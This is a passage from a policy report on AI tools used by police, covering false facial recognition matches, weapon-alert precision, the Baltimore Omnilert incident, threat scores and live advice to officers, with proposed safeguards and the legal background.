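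According to the judgment, the officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but they still questioned him and threatened him with arrest. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group supporting his legal case, adds in *Facial recognition fight* that they inspected him for scars and tattoos and that the stop lasted more than 20 minutes. Looking for scars is a sensible check. The fault was that the stop continued despite the officers' doubts and his identity documents.

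Relatives are a predictable source of false matches. Brothers often share a surname and sometimes an address, so an officer who suspects a family resemblance should rely on the first name and date of birth.

The Metropolitan Police handled its later false alerts much better. In the year to September 2025, it arrested none of the ten people whom the cameras wrongly flagged. Officers left four of them alone and cleared up the other six cases in conversations of under five minutes. The force does not explain why officers did not stop the four. If they did so because they saw that the faces differed, the visual check caught four errors out of ten, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere between about 12 and 74 percent. Eight of the ten people were Black, according to BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025).

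These officers worked in teams near a van, had special training and saw both photographs before they approached anyone. An officer alone with a pair of glasses has few of those advantages, so the London figures are probably close to the best a force can expect.

The High Court dismissed Thompson's challenge in April 2026 but did not decide whether the stop was lawful, because he had withdrawn that part of the claim in a settlement under which the force paid him. The judges considered only whether the force's policy, adopted in September 2024, seven months after the stop, limits officers' discretion clearly enough. Thompson and his fellow claimant, Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) discusses how much this narrow framing left unanswered. Thompson is seeking to appeal. Whatever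 the outcome, a force cannot cite the judgment as approval for holding someone its own officers doubt is the right person.

South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* describes a study in the journal Data & Policy, which found that under British law even a correct alert does not by itself give police the reasonable suspicion they need to detain someone for questioning. If so, a person flagged by the cameras may decline to answer and walk away, unless the officer has other grounds to detain them.

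### A checking procedure for the street

The times in this table are estimates, and a force should replace them with measurements from rehearsals.

| Step | Time | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the photographs before approaching | 10 seconds | False alerts mostly involve faces that look alike |
| Look for a fact that rules the person out | 10 seconds | The record may be old or incomplete |
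| Ask a second reviewer who has not seen the score | 30 seconds | The person may leave, or both reviewers may make the same mistake |
| Approach and ask an open question | 30 seconds | A wanted person can lie, and an innocent one may refuse to answer |
| Accept ordinary proof of identity | 60 seconds | Some documents are forged, and some people carry none |
| Let the person go and explain why | 30 seconds | The officer may prolong the stop to avoid admitting a mistake |

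The whole procedure takes just under three minutes, including 50 seconds before the officer says anything. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about 70 metres in those 50 seconds. The officer can follow at a distance, but on a busy street some people will get away. For a missing child, a force may reasonably skip the second reviewer and let the officer speak to the child at once. If police believe a suspect is armed, the force should use the 50 seconds to send more officers, because a mistaken armed stop could kill someone.

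When comparing photographs, officers should look at features that change slowly, such as ears, moles and scars, before hair, glasses or weight. They should be able to answer "can't tell" as well as "same" or "different", and if they can't tell, they should drop the identification unless other evidence points to the person.

**Ruling the person out.** Evidence against a match is often much stronger than evidence for it. Suppose a quarter of men fit the height on the record. Finding that a man fits multiplies the odds that the alert is right by four at most, which would raise a 21 percent chance to about 52 percent. Finding that he is eight inches too tall almost certainly rules him out. The device should therefore show the listed person's height, age, scars and tattoos beside the photographs, and show whether that person is already in prison. Recorded heights can be wrong by an inch or two,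 so the force has to decide how large a difference counts as a mismatch.

The second reviewer should work away from the scene and see neither the match score nor the first officer's opinion. If each reviewer accepts 14 percent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept about 2 percent, but if the same pairs of faces fool them both, the figure stays at 14 percent. The real figure is probably between the two, since some lookalikes fool almost everybody. A reviewer may also start approving everything, which a supervisor can detect by mixing in pairs of photographs known not to match.

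Searches by phone app often have no such reviewer, because the officer who starts the search also judges the result. In November, Privacy International (2026) noted that the Metropolitan Police had begun a six-month trial of such an app with 100 officers. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, has argued that officers will no longer have to take someone to a police station just to identify them. That benefits anyone who would otherwise spend hours there. Waiting for a second opinion does the least harm in this situation, because the person is already standing with the officer, who will not lose them in half a minute.

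An officer should ask "What is your date of birth?" and compare the answer with the record. If the officer instead reads the record aloud and asks whether it is correct, a frightened or confused person may agree even when it is wrong. Only about one stranger in 365 shares a given birthday, even ignoring the year, so a matching date is far stronger evidence than a matching height. A different date is weaker evidence of a mistaken identification when the person only states it, because a wanted person has a reason to lie.

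Before approaching someone, the officer should be able to name evidence that would end the stop, such as a driving licence with a matching photograph and a name other than the wanted person's. Officers should weigh the risk of forgery against the number of innocent people they would clear. Suppose they approach 100 people, of whom 65 are wanted and 35 are not, and one in 20 of the wanted people carries a convincing forgery. If officers accept documents, they will let about three wanted people go and clear up to 35 innocent ones. They can catch some forgeries by checking the licence number with the authority that issued it. They should suspect forgery only if the document has a specific defect, and they must not count the alert itself as one.

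Some people carry no documents, and in many places they are not required to. The officer can check the name and date of birth they give against an official record that has its own photograph. Refusing to give fingerprints is not evidence of guilt where the person has the right to refuse.

Limiting a stop to five minutes from the first word would have been enough for all six people London officers spoke to in 2024–25, and would have ended Thompson's stop at least 15 minutes sooner. The device can time the stop. At five minutes, the officer either lets the person go or gives a supervisor a reason for continuing that does not depend on the face match. Officers may come to treat five minutes as an allowance, so their instructions should require them to end the stop as soon as the match fails.

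The officer should then tell the person what happened and how to complain. Someone who resembles a listed face may set off the same alert the next day. Raising the match threshold for the one reference photograph that caused the alert would make this less likely, and it requires no data about the person police stopped. Storing the innocent person's face could also prevent repeat alerts, but it would leave them with a permanent biometric record because of a mistake.

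The log needs a category for alerts that nobody resolved. The Metropolitan Police already separate confirmed from unconfirmed alerts in their deployment records, and list one of the eight alerts in Hammersmith on 8 January 2026 as unconfirmed. If a force counted unresolved alerts as correct, its accuracy figures would improve whenever an officer failed to establish whether an alert was right.

A buyer can test the procedure with volunteers who resemble people on a dummy watchlist, preferably including those people's brothers and sisters. A requirement might read: "In 50 rehearsed false alerts, officers arrest nobody, and at least 45 of the volunteers are free to go within five minutes." The figures are placeholders. Some volunteers should be irritable and some should have no documents, since not everyone police stop by mistake will be calm and carrying identification.

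### When an arrest needs other evidence

Some American authorities now require evidence besides a face match before police can obtain an arrest warrant. Detroit accepted such a rule in its settlement with Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested in January 2020. According to Yu and Wessler, Detroit's officers may no longer request a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. Yu and Wessler also say that Indiana has put a similar protection into state law. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

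The Detroit rule is well designed because it specifies the kind of evidence that only looks independent. A rule that simply required "additional evidence" would have allowed the line-up in Trevis Williams's case, and perhaps the comparison with Angela Lipps's licence photograph.

Courts may be moving in the same direction. In Osorio's case, Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled in November 2026 that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion. At this stage, he refused to give the detective the immunity that often protects American officials from such lawsuits. He also saw good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The ruling lets the lawsuit go ahead but does not settle the facts, which the detective disputes.

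Rules about warrant applications don't cover every arrest that an officer-facing system can prompt. The officer who arrested Killinger did so on the spot, without applying for a warrant. With a live watchlist, the warrant often exists already, and the officer needs to corroborate that the person in the street is the one it names. A force has to write its own rule for these arrests: "No officer arrests a person on the strength of a face match and visual comparisons alone, however many people made them. At least one fact that does not depend on the face must connect the person to the watchlist entry." A date of birth, a fingerprint or a distinctive tattoo on the arm would meet this requirement.

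A dangerous suspect could escape while an officer looks for that fact. But a fingerprint or document check usually takes a minute or two, and in many countries officers may briefly detain someone on less evidence than an arrest requires. If the person attacks somebody or draws a weapon, the officer can act on that, whether or not the face match was right.

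## Limiting escalation from threat alerts and risk scores

A warning that somebody is armed changes how an officer behaves before anyone has checked it. Officers can usually check an identity in a minute or two, but they have much less time to check a warning like this.

### How a warning can create the danger it predicts

Suppose an officer's glasses label a man outside a station "possible weapon". He is holding a phone. The officer now expects a gun, so she approaches quickly with her pistol drawn and shouts at him to show his hands. The man jumps and spins round, still holding the phone. To her, he looks like an armed man turning to fire. If she had walked up and said good evening, he would probably have stayed where he was.

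If an officer draws a gun because of an alert and the suspect jumps, that reaction is poor evidence of a weapon, because most unarmed people would jump too. An officer who takes it as confirmation counts the alert twice, first as a reason to draw and then through the fright that the drawn gun caused. The mistake can also remain in the records, where "Suspect made a sudden movement" is true but makes the alert look sensible afterwards.

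Drawing a gun may distort what an officer sees. *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns* describes a randomized trial in which people who held a gun were more likely to think someone else had one.

Radio messages can also lead to escalation. In November 2014, a dispatcher sent police in Cleveland, Ohio, to a report of a Black male on some swings pointing a gun at people. Within seconds of arriving, an officer shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with an airsoft pistol. The caller had said the gun was probably fake, but the message to the officers left that out. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018) use the case in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* to show why warnings need study. They estimate from a newspaper database that dispatchers had given officers some information before 64 percent of American police shootings, often including whether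 the person was armed.

Gillooly (2019) describes how, when a call is labelled high priority, more police cars respond, and officers drive faster and prepare for danger. In later research quoted by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), Gillooly found that officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to code a mental health or public assault call as high priority if the dispatch centre had already done so. The officers could see the situation for themselves by then, so the label can apparently still influence their judgment after they arrive.

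### Experiments on warnings and shooting

The best-known experiment is Taylor's *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), which put 306 serving officers through a firearms simulator. Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the design. The officers came from 18 American agencies and had an average of 11 years' experience. All of them heard a recorded call about a possible trespasser peering into the windows of a house. One third of them heard nothing more, another third heard an update that he appeared to be holding a gun, and the rest heard an update that he appeared to be talking on a phone.

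Each officer then faced a video of a man with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds, the man quickly pulled out either a handgun or a phone, as if to film the officer.

| What the officers heard | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| Nothing about an object | 28% |
| "Appeared to be holding a gun" | 62% |
| "Appeared to be talking on a cellphone" | 6% |

Only about 50 officers in each group saw the phone, so the 34-point gap between the first two rows could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 52 points. Even a 16-point gap would be a large effect for one sentence. When the man produced a gun, every officer shot him, whatever the message had been. False reassurance is also dangerous, because officers who expected a phone fired much later. Taylor noticed this delay but did not report a measurement of it.

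The most important similarity between the experiment and an overlay is that a short message of uncertain accuracy comes before a decision made with almost no time to think. The experiment differs in that the message was a human voice that officers had learned to trust, it came before they arrived, and they could not step behind a car or wait for a colleague. *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020) quotes Taylor's practical conclusion that officers should use tactics that give them more time.

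Johnson and his colleagues used text, which is closer to what glasses would display. They showed 51 police officers and 102 students photographs of men holding a gun or a harmless object. Participants had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before half the photographs, a line of text described the man as armed. This was right 75 percent of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. When the text did not mention a weapon, 25 percent of the men were armed.

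| Text before the photograph | Wrong answers when the man was armed | Wrong answers when he was unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Described him as armed | 15.9% | 20.2% |
| Did not mention a weapon | 22.0% | 14.7% |

These rates combine officers and students. Officers made fewer mistakes overall, 15 percent compared with 21 percent for students. The warnings helped people notice real guns but also made them "shoot" more unarmed men, by roughly the same amount. However, participants pressed a button in response to a photograph, which is very different from a street encounter, where the other person can react to the officer.

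Potts, Hawken and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual reality for law enforcement training*, found that a warning made no significant difference to the responses of 77 volunteers at a policing conference, about half of whom worked in law enforcement. The volunteers used a headset and a controller shaped like a gun. The test could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people were divided between gun and phone scenarios, and between a warning and no warning. *Deep-Breathing Biofeedback Trainability in a Virtual-Reality Action Game* found a pattern closer to Taylor's among police trainers playing a virtual-reality game. Of the friendly figures that the trainers shot by mistake, more had the body type that a radio message had described as probably hostile.

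None of these warnings came from a machine, but *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested machine advice in a simulated drone mission, with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to recall how one of them was marked. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

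When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online. In the laboratory, 72 percent of first answers were right, compared with 54 percent of final answers after a disagreement. Online, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent. Agreement did less obvious harm by making people more confident even though it carried no information.

A human-like robot was barely more persuasive than a machine that displayed its assessments in a text box, which changed people's minds 65 percent of the time. A plain message on a lens could therefore be nearly as influential as a robot. However, the participants were not police, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real target identification. Some of the deference was reasonable, because people had a shaky memory of the image and no way to learn that the robot was guessing.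 An officer whose force never publishes its weapon detector's error rate is in a similar position.

No experiment cited here gave police officers live alerts on glasses and measured whom they shot. A large experiment of this kind is feasible. *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* tested whether race, behaviour and scenario affected the decisions of 659 Milwaukee officers, but it did not test warnings. A supplier that wants to sell threat alerts could pay for a similar study in which the groups differ only in the message shown on the glasses.

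### How often a weapon alert would be right

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of weapons and wrongly flags 1 percent of unarmed people. If 1 person in 1,000 is armed, a crowd of 100,000 includes 100 armed people, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 unarmed people, so about 9 percent of its 1,094 alerts are correct. That percentage depends on the share of people in the crowd who are armed, just as the precision of face alerts depends on the crowd.

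| Share of people who are armed | Correct alerts per 100,000 people | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1% |

If 1 person in 1,000 is armed, an officer whose glasses scan 3,000 people in an eight-hour shift would get about 33 alerts, or one every 15 minutes, and 30 of them would be false. For half the alerts to be right in that crowd, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 unarmed person in 1,050.

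Many of the correct alerts would not indicate a threat either. In more than half of American states, most adults can legally carry a handgun without a permit, so detecting a holstered pistol there does not by itself show that someone is committing a crime.

An experiment by Johnson and colleagues gives a rough idea of how such alerts might affect decisions. Warning people that a man was armed cut missed guns by 6.1 percentage points when he was armed and raised mistaken shots by 5.5 points when he was not. If 1,000 warnings were 75 percent right, as in the experiment, they would prevent about 46 missed guns and cause about 14 mistaken shots. If only 9 percent were right, they would prevent about five missed guns and cause about 50 mistaken shots. If both errors count as equally bad, warnings prevent more errors than they cause only when more than about 47 percent of them are right.

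This is an illustration, not a forecast of deaths. Officers who knew that nine in ten alerts were wrong would presumably discount them, and in the experiment the absence of a warning hinted that the man was unarmed. But the illustration shows that a weapon detector's warnings could either save officers or lead them to kill innocent people, depending largely on the detector's precision.

### The Baltimore alert

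On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert, a system that searches school camera video for objects that look like guns, flagged him. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the times.

| Time | What happened |
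|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety managers and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, looking for a "suspicious person with a weapon" |

Officers arrived with guns drawn 17 minutes after the cancellation. According to the lawsuit that Allen and three friends filed in November 2026, the officers ordered the four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that the officers then huddled over the picture from the alert, and that several concluded it looked more like a bag than a weapon. They reached this correct conclusion only after pointing guns at the boys.

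Human review caught the false alert only on the second check. According to the lawsuit, the software had estimated a 90 percent probability of a gun. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's own monitoring staff looked at the alert and forwarded it. Three officials then reviewed the alert and rejected it within two minutes.

The cancellation did not reach everyone acting on the alert. The principal was supposed to receive Omnilert messages for information only, with no role in approving them. According to The Baltimore Banner's summary of a report by the state's inspector general for education, she opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed it only after police told her they had cleared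 the school grounds.

Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, ten of them in the police department. When more people receive an alert, more people can restart a response that someone else has stopped. The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year.

*Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the teenagers, recommends logging cancellations automatically in the dispatch system, having dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone, and telling officers when a call began with AI. By the lawyers' account, the principal had forwarded a screenshot of the original alert. A screenshot would not show a later cancellation, so the dispatcher's check is the last chance to learn of one before officers are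 sent.

An alert system includes the program and also the people and messages that carry its output to an armed officer. The superintendent said that the program had done what it was supposed to do by signaling an alert for humans to check, but that fairly describes only the first two minutes.

The inspector general's figures suggest that nearly all of the software's raw alerts would need no police response if they were shown on an officer's glasses. Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96 percent of what the software flagged, and fewer than 1 percent of the alerts they passed on required a call to police. If both figures cover similar alerts, fewer than 1 in 2,500 flags needed a police response. This rate is not the same as precision because, as Matthews points out, some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. In Baltimore, two layers of people screened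 the software's output before it reached police. An officer-facing detector without reviewers would send every flag directly to an armed officer.

Omnilert may also have missed a gun. A student injured in a January 2025 shooting at a Nashville school is suing the company, alleging that its system was running but did not detect the attacker's handgun. The allegation has not been proven in court.

### Beware in Fresno

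An officer can check a weapon alert by looking for the weapon, but no search can show that a person's threat score was wrong.

In January 2016, The Washington Post described how police in Fresno, California, used Beware, a program made by Intrado, when they answered emergency calls. An operator could enter an address or a name, and the program searched arrest reports, property records, commercial databases and social media. It then rated the person or the address green, yellow or red. Intrado treated its rating method as a trade secret, so the police could not explain a rating to the person concerned or to their own officers.

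At a council hearing in November 2015, councilman Clinton Olivier asked the police chief, Jerry Dyer, to look him up. Olivier was rated green, but his house was rated yellow. Dyer suggested a previous resident might be the reason. Olivier objected that officers would treat whoever opened the door as the person behind the yellow rating. Another resident had reportedly received a higher rating because she tweeted about a card game called Rage.

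The newspaper's account also contains the best argument for Beware. During one call, the program gave a red rating to a man who was threatening his former girlfriend. Police found that he had a firearm conviction and links to a gang, and called in a negotiator. The man, who did have a gun, surrendered.

The conviction was the useful information in that case, and it was a specific fact that the police could have looked up in a record without a score. The colour rating added only Intrado's opinion of how the facts combined. Dyer said he would work with the company to switch the colour ratings off.

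### What Edmonton's safety flags would tell an officer

Edmonton's caution list raises the same problem in a milder form. The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras* quotes acting superintendent Kurt Martin as saying officers would look for "officer safety flags and cautions from previous interactions". Because the trial ran in silent mode, nobody yet knows how officers would respond to these warnings.

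A flag such as "violent or assaultive" shows that someone in the police once entered that label. It leaves out when the incident happened, whether the person had a weapon, whether they were convicted, and whether they were drunk, ill or 17 at the time. "Escape risk" is even less useful for judging danger, since someone who once ran from custody may never have hurt anybody.

The system may also give the label to the wrong person. In the earlier example with 72 percent alert precision, more than a quarter of "violent" labels would go to someone who only resembles the person on the list.

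The cameras' short range further limits the benefit. According to The Record, they processed faces within 13 feet, about four metres. By the time a warning arrives, the officer has already walked up to the person and has little room to step back.

A flag can also lead to more flags. Suppose an officer sees that a man is flagged as violent and immediately grabs his arm, and the man pulls away. The officer records that he resisted, and the next officer sees a man with two violent incidents. To prevent this, the record should show whether a flag was on the screen before the new incident began, and if it was, a supervisor should review the incident before it adds to the man's flags.

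### Requirements for threat messages

Five requirements follow from the experiments and these cases.

| Requirement | Message that fails | Message that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the camera sees, not what the person intends | "Hostile. Armed" | "Object in right hand. May be a gun", with the picture |
| Give the source and age of any record | "Violent" | "Police report, 2019. Punched an officer. No weapon" |
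| Give no overall danger score | A red box, or "Threat 87" | No score or colour |
| Never recommend force | "Draw your weapon" | "Object in right hand. May be a gun" |
| Make a cancellation as noticeable as the alert | The alert quietly disappears | The same vibration, then "7:06. Gun alert withdrawn" |

A buyer can test most of these by asking the supplier for a complete list of the phrases that the device can display. If a reviewer finds a word for mood, character or intention, or an instruction to draw, aim or shoot, the device fails. A system that composes its own sentences has no complete list, so threat messages should use fixed templates even if other functions do not. (Suggestions about stepping back or waiting for a colleague need separate rules.)

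The ban on danger scores slows officers down, because three separate facts take longer to read than one score. But an officer can compare "punched an officer in 2019" with the elderly man in front of her, which she cannot do with a score of 87. If the facts are too long to read in the time available, the control room can read them out while she is on her way.

Cancellations need the most detailed rules, because in Baltimore a correct decision existed and did no good. They could read as follows:

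- Every device that received an alert receives its cancellation within five seconds, with the same sound or vibration.
- The cancellation covers the alert picture, even when the officer has enlarged it, and stays until the officer acknowledges it.
- If an officer does not acknowledge it within ten seconds, the control room calls by radio.
- An alert expires after two minutes unless a reviewer renews it, and the expiry time appears inside the picture itself.
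- Dispatchers cannot send officers to a cancelled or expired alert until a designated reviewer has looked at it again.

The numbers are starting points for a trial. The expiry rule matters most when a device loses its connection, because it can't receive a cancellation. The rule would also have helped at Kenwood, where the principal passed on an alert that was 13 minutes old.

A cancelled gun alert should read "Gun alert withdrawn", which returns the officer to what she knew before the alert. "Unarmed" would be a new claim that nobody has checked, and officers in Taylor's study seemed slower to fire when they expected a phone but faced a real gun.

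### The case for early warning

Police have good reason to want warnings. In an experiment described in *Shoot or Don’t Shoot?*, suspects with a gun pointed at the ground took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire, while officers already aiming at them took 380 milliseconds to shoot back. An officer who waits to see the gun come up may therefore be too late even in ideal conditions. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, correct warnings also reduced the number of guns that people missed.

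A rule that withheld a warning about a likely gun from an approaching officer would be hard to defend. Taylor accepts that dispatchers will pass on weapon reports and that officers will use them. The useful questions for a buyer are when a warning arrives and what the officer can still do with it.

A warning that comes while officers are driving to a call can change how they approach it. They can park further away, put a wall between themselves and the suspect, wait for colleagues or call a negotiator, as in Fresno. These steps also protect an unarmed person if the warning is wrong, because they give everyone more time. A reviewer can also check the picture while the officers are driving, as the Baltimore officials did in two minutes.

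When the same warning appears on a lens and the person is four metres away, the officer can do little except draw a weapon. The warning may also pull the officer's eyes to the wrong place. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of eye-tracking research, links accurate decisions to looking at the right things at the right time. In one study it covers, elite officers who correctly shot armed suspects increased their fixation on the object in the suspect's hand from 18 to 71 percent. A label beside the head or a flashing box round the body can take attention away from the hands.

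A reasonable compromise would be to send officers reviewed warnings, with the picture attached, while they are on their way to a call. Direct weapon alerts during an encounter should stay off until trials with officers, on the streets where they will work, show that at least half the alerts are right. That threshold is close to the break-even point above, and a force that considers shooting an innocent person worse than missing a gun should set it higher. Once an officer has drawn a gun, the device should pass on cancellations but no new labels from old records.

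The force also has to say what a weapon alert permits. Under one workable rule, an officer with an unconfirmed alert may keep her distance, take cover, call for help and look, but may not point a gun at anyone unless she sees something herself that suggests a weapon. Some officers will object that this delays them by half a second, but if they aimed on every alert from a detector whose alerts are correct 9 percent of the time, they would point guns at about ten unarmed people for each armed one.

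### Force, mistakes and the law

American courts judge police use of force under the Fourth Amendment. In Graham v. Connor (1989), the Supreme Court held that force must be objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, without hindsight. Courts look especially at the seriousness of the crime, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. An officer who reasonably but mistakenly believes a person has a gun can therefore use force lawfully.

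In Barnes v. Felix (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts judging a police officer's use of force must consider all the relevant circumstances, including the events that led up to it. Officer Roberto Felix had stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston in 2016 after a radio message about unpaid tolls on the car Barnes was driving. Barnes began to drive away, and Felix jumped onto the doorsill and shot him about two seconds later. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, under a rule known as the "moment of threat", which the Supreme Court rejected.

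Under the ruling, an officer can cite a false weapon alert as a reason for expecting a gun. The injured person can respond that the officer knew most alerts were wrong, did not look at the picture, or ran up with a drawn pistol when she could have waited behind a car. The Court left open whether creating the danger counts against an officer. In County of Los Angeles v. Mendez (2017), it had held that an earlier unlawful act by the police does not automatically make later force unlawful.

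A false alert could therefore excuse force, but a screen showing "gun" should not be enough by itself. The nearest precedent on weak warnings is Florida v. J.L. (2000). An anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. The Supreme Court held that the tip alone did not justify stopping and searching him, although he did have a gun, because the police had no reason to think the caller was reliable. Unlike an anonymous caller's reliability, software's can be measured. Courts have not set a required percentage of correct alerts, but a record showing that 9 percent are right would make an unconfirmed alert a weak basis for a stop and a much weaker one for shooting someone.

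An English criminal court judges an officer's use of force by the facts as she honestly believed them to be, even if her belief was unreasonable. In a civil claim, the belief must also be reasonable. An officer who sincerely trusted a bad alert could therefore be innocent of a crime while her police force still has to pay damages.

In all these systems, an officer who never received a cancellation is easier to defend than the organisation that failed to deliver it. The European Court of Human Rights drew that distinction in McCann v. United Kingdom (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish paramilitary group, after their superiors told them as a certainty that the three had a car bomb they could set off by pressing a button. The car contained no bomb, and none of the three carried a weapon or a detonator. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly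 believed what they had been told. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. A police force that sends "armed" to an officer's glasses when its own records support only "may be a gun" risks repeating that failure.

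## Giving officers live advice on what to say or do

Advice such as "ask him to step out of the car" is harder for an officer to check than a weapon alert. Researchers have apparently not yet tested such advice in real encounters. The closest evidence comes from studies of body-camera recordings, software that gives officers feedback after a shift, and software that drafts their reports.

### Five kinds of advice

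| Kind | Example | What a wrong answer can do | Can the officer notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | "He says the car is his cousin's" | Turn a denial into an admission, or get a "yes" to a question nobody understood | Rarely, without knowing the language |
| Reminder of a required step | "Give the reason for the stop" | Repeat a step, or leave one out | Usually, because officers learn the steps in training |
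| Law or policy | "One working brake light is enough" | Cause an unlawful stop, search or arrest | Only by reading the rule itself |
| Tone | "Speak more slowly" | Make the officer sound scripted, or too gentle when a shout is necessary | Often, but only after speaking |
| Tactics | "Step back and wait for a colleague" | Send the officer into traffic, or delay help for an injured person | Sometimes, if there is time to look |

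The risk of translation depends on what the officer is asking. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* describes body-camera software that translates more than 50 languages live. A mistake in directions to a museum may only delay a tourist, but a mistake in a request to search a car can invalidate the driver's consent. In United States v. Cruz-Zamora (2018), a Kansas trooper had used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car, and the Spanish question meant something like "Can I find the car?" The trooper searched and found drugs, but a federal judge threw out the evidence because the driver had not clearly agreed. Translating the Spanish back into English might not have exposed the mistake, since the same software could turn the faulty Spanish into the sentence the trooper intended.

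Answering officers' legal questions is risky because an officer who needs to ask usually can't tell whether the answer is right. In Heien v. North Carolina (2014), an officer stopped a car for having one broken brake light, although state law required only one working light. The Supreme Court upheld the stop because the wording of the law made his mistake reasonable. Courts have not settled whether they would excuse an officer who trusted software that misread a clear law, and a buyer should not assume they would.

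Refusing to give officers an approved legal tool is also risky, because some will ask a general chatbot on their own phones instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that some officers already use public AI tools, and that about three quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers. Few agencies that small employ anyone who can assess an AI product.

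Reminders are the safest kind of live advice, because a force can write them in advance and a lawyer can check every one. Since 2024, for example, California has required officers to give the reason for a traffic stop before asking questions about an offence, unless there is an imminent threat. Software can display that reminder as the officer opens the car door, without analysing the conversation.

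Tactical advice has the weakest evidence behind it. *Knowledge, Skills, and Abilities for Managing Potentially Volatile Police–Public Interactions*, a research review, notes that much of what is known about calming people down comes from outside policing. A force could reasonably use tactical suggestions while officers are driving to a call, when a dispatcher can correct them, and turn them off during the encounter.

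### What researchers found in recordings

*Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2017) studied 981 traffic stops made by 245 officers in Oakland, California, in April 2014. The drivers were Black in 682 stops and white in 299. Seventy people read 414 of the officers' remarks, without knowing the driver's race, and rated how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial each one was. The researchers then built a statistical model that predicts these ratings from features of the wording, such as apologies, thanks and titles like "sir", and used it to score all 36,738 remarks.

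Voigt and colleagues found that officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers, even after controlling for the officer's race, the result of the stop and whether there was a search. White drivers were 57 percent more likely to hear a remark ranked in the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61 percent more likely to hear one ranked in the least respectful tenth. A few rude officers did not account for the gap. It was already present in the first 5 percent of the stop, before most drivers had said much, so the drivers' words cannot fully explain it. The researchers do not claim to know the cause.

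*Escalated police stops of Black men are linguistically and psychologically distinct* (Rho, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) compared stops that escalated with those that didn't, using the officer's first 45 words, which took less than 30 seconds on average. The sample was 577 routine stops of Black drivers, 81 of which led to a search, handcuffs or an arrest, according to America's Black Holocaust Museum's *For Black drivers, a police officer's first 45 words are a portent*. Stops that escalated were nearly three times as likely to begin with an order, Rho told radio reporter Greenfieldboyce (2023). Officers in those stops were also less likely to give a reason.

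The researchers then played the openings to 188 Black men. When an officer gave orders without explaining why, the men predicted escalation in more than 84 percent of cases, according to WYSU (2023). They worried about force 80 percent of the time, although officers used no force in any of the stops.

### Why a live prompt might not change the outcome

The link between an officer's opening order and a later search is not enough reason for glasses to warn the officer. An officer who already suspects that a driver has a gun is more likely both to begin with "hands on the wheel" and to search the car. In such a stop, the suspicion causes both the order and the search, so softer wording would not prevent the search. WNYC's *For Black drivers, a police officer's first 45 words are a portent* reports that the researchers controlled for the officer's race and gender and the local crime rate, but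 body-camera audio doesn't record what an officer was thinking while walking to the car.

The warning would also often be wrong. Suppose 30 percent of the 81 escalated stops and 10 percent of the other 496 began with an order (both percentages are invented, but they keep the threefold ratio). The warning would then apply to about 24 stops that escalated and about 50 that did not, so about two in three warnings would be false alarms.

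Timing is a more basic problem. Software can't judge an officer's first 45 words until the officer has said them, so only a prompt that appears beforehand can improve the opening. Because that prompt can't respond to the conversation, it is in practice a reminder, which doesn't require AI.

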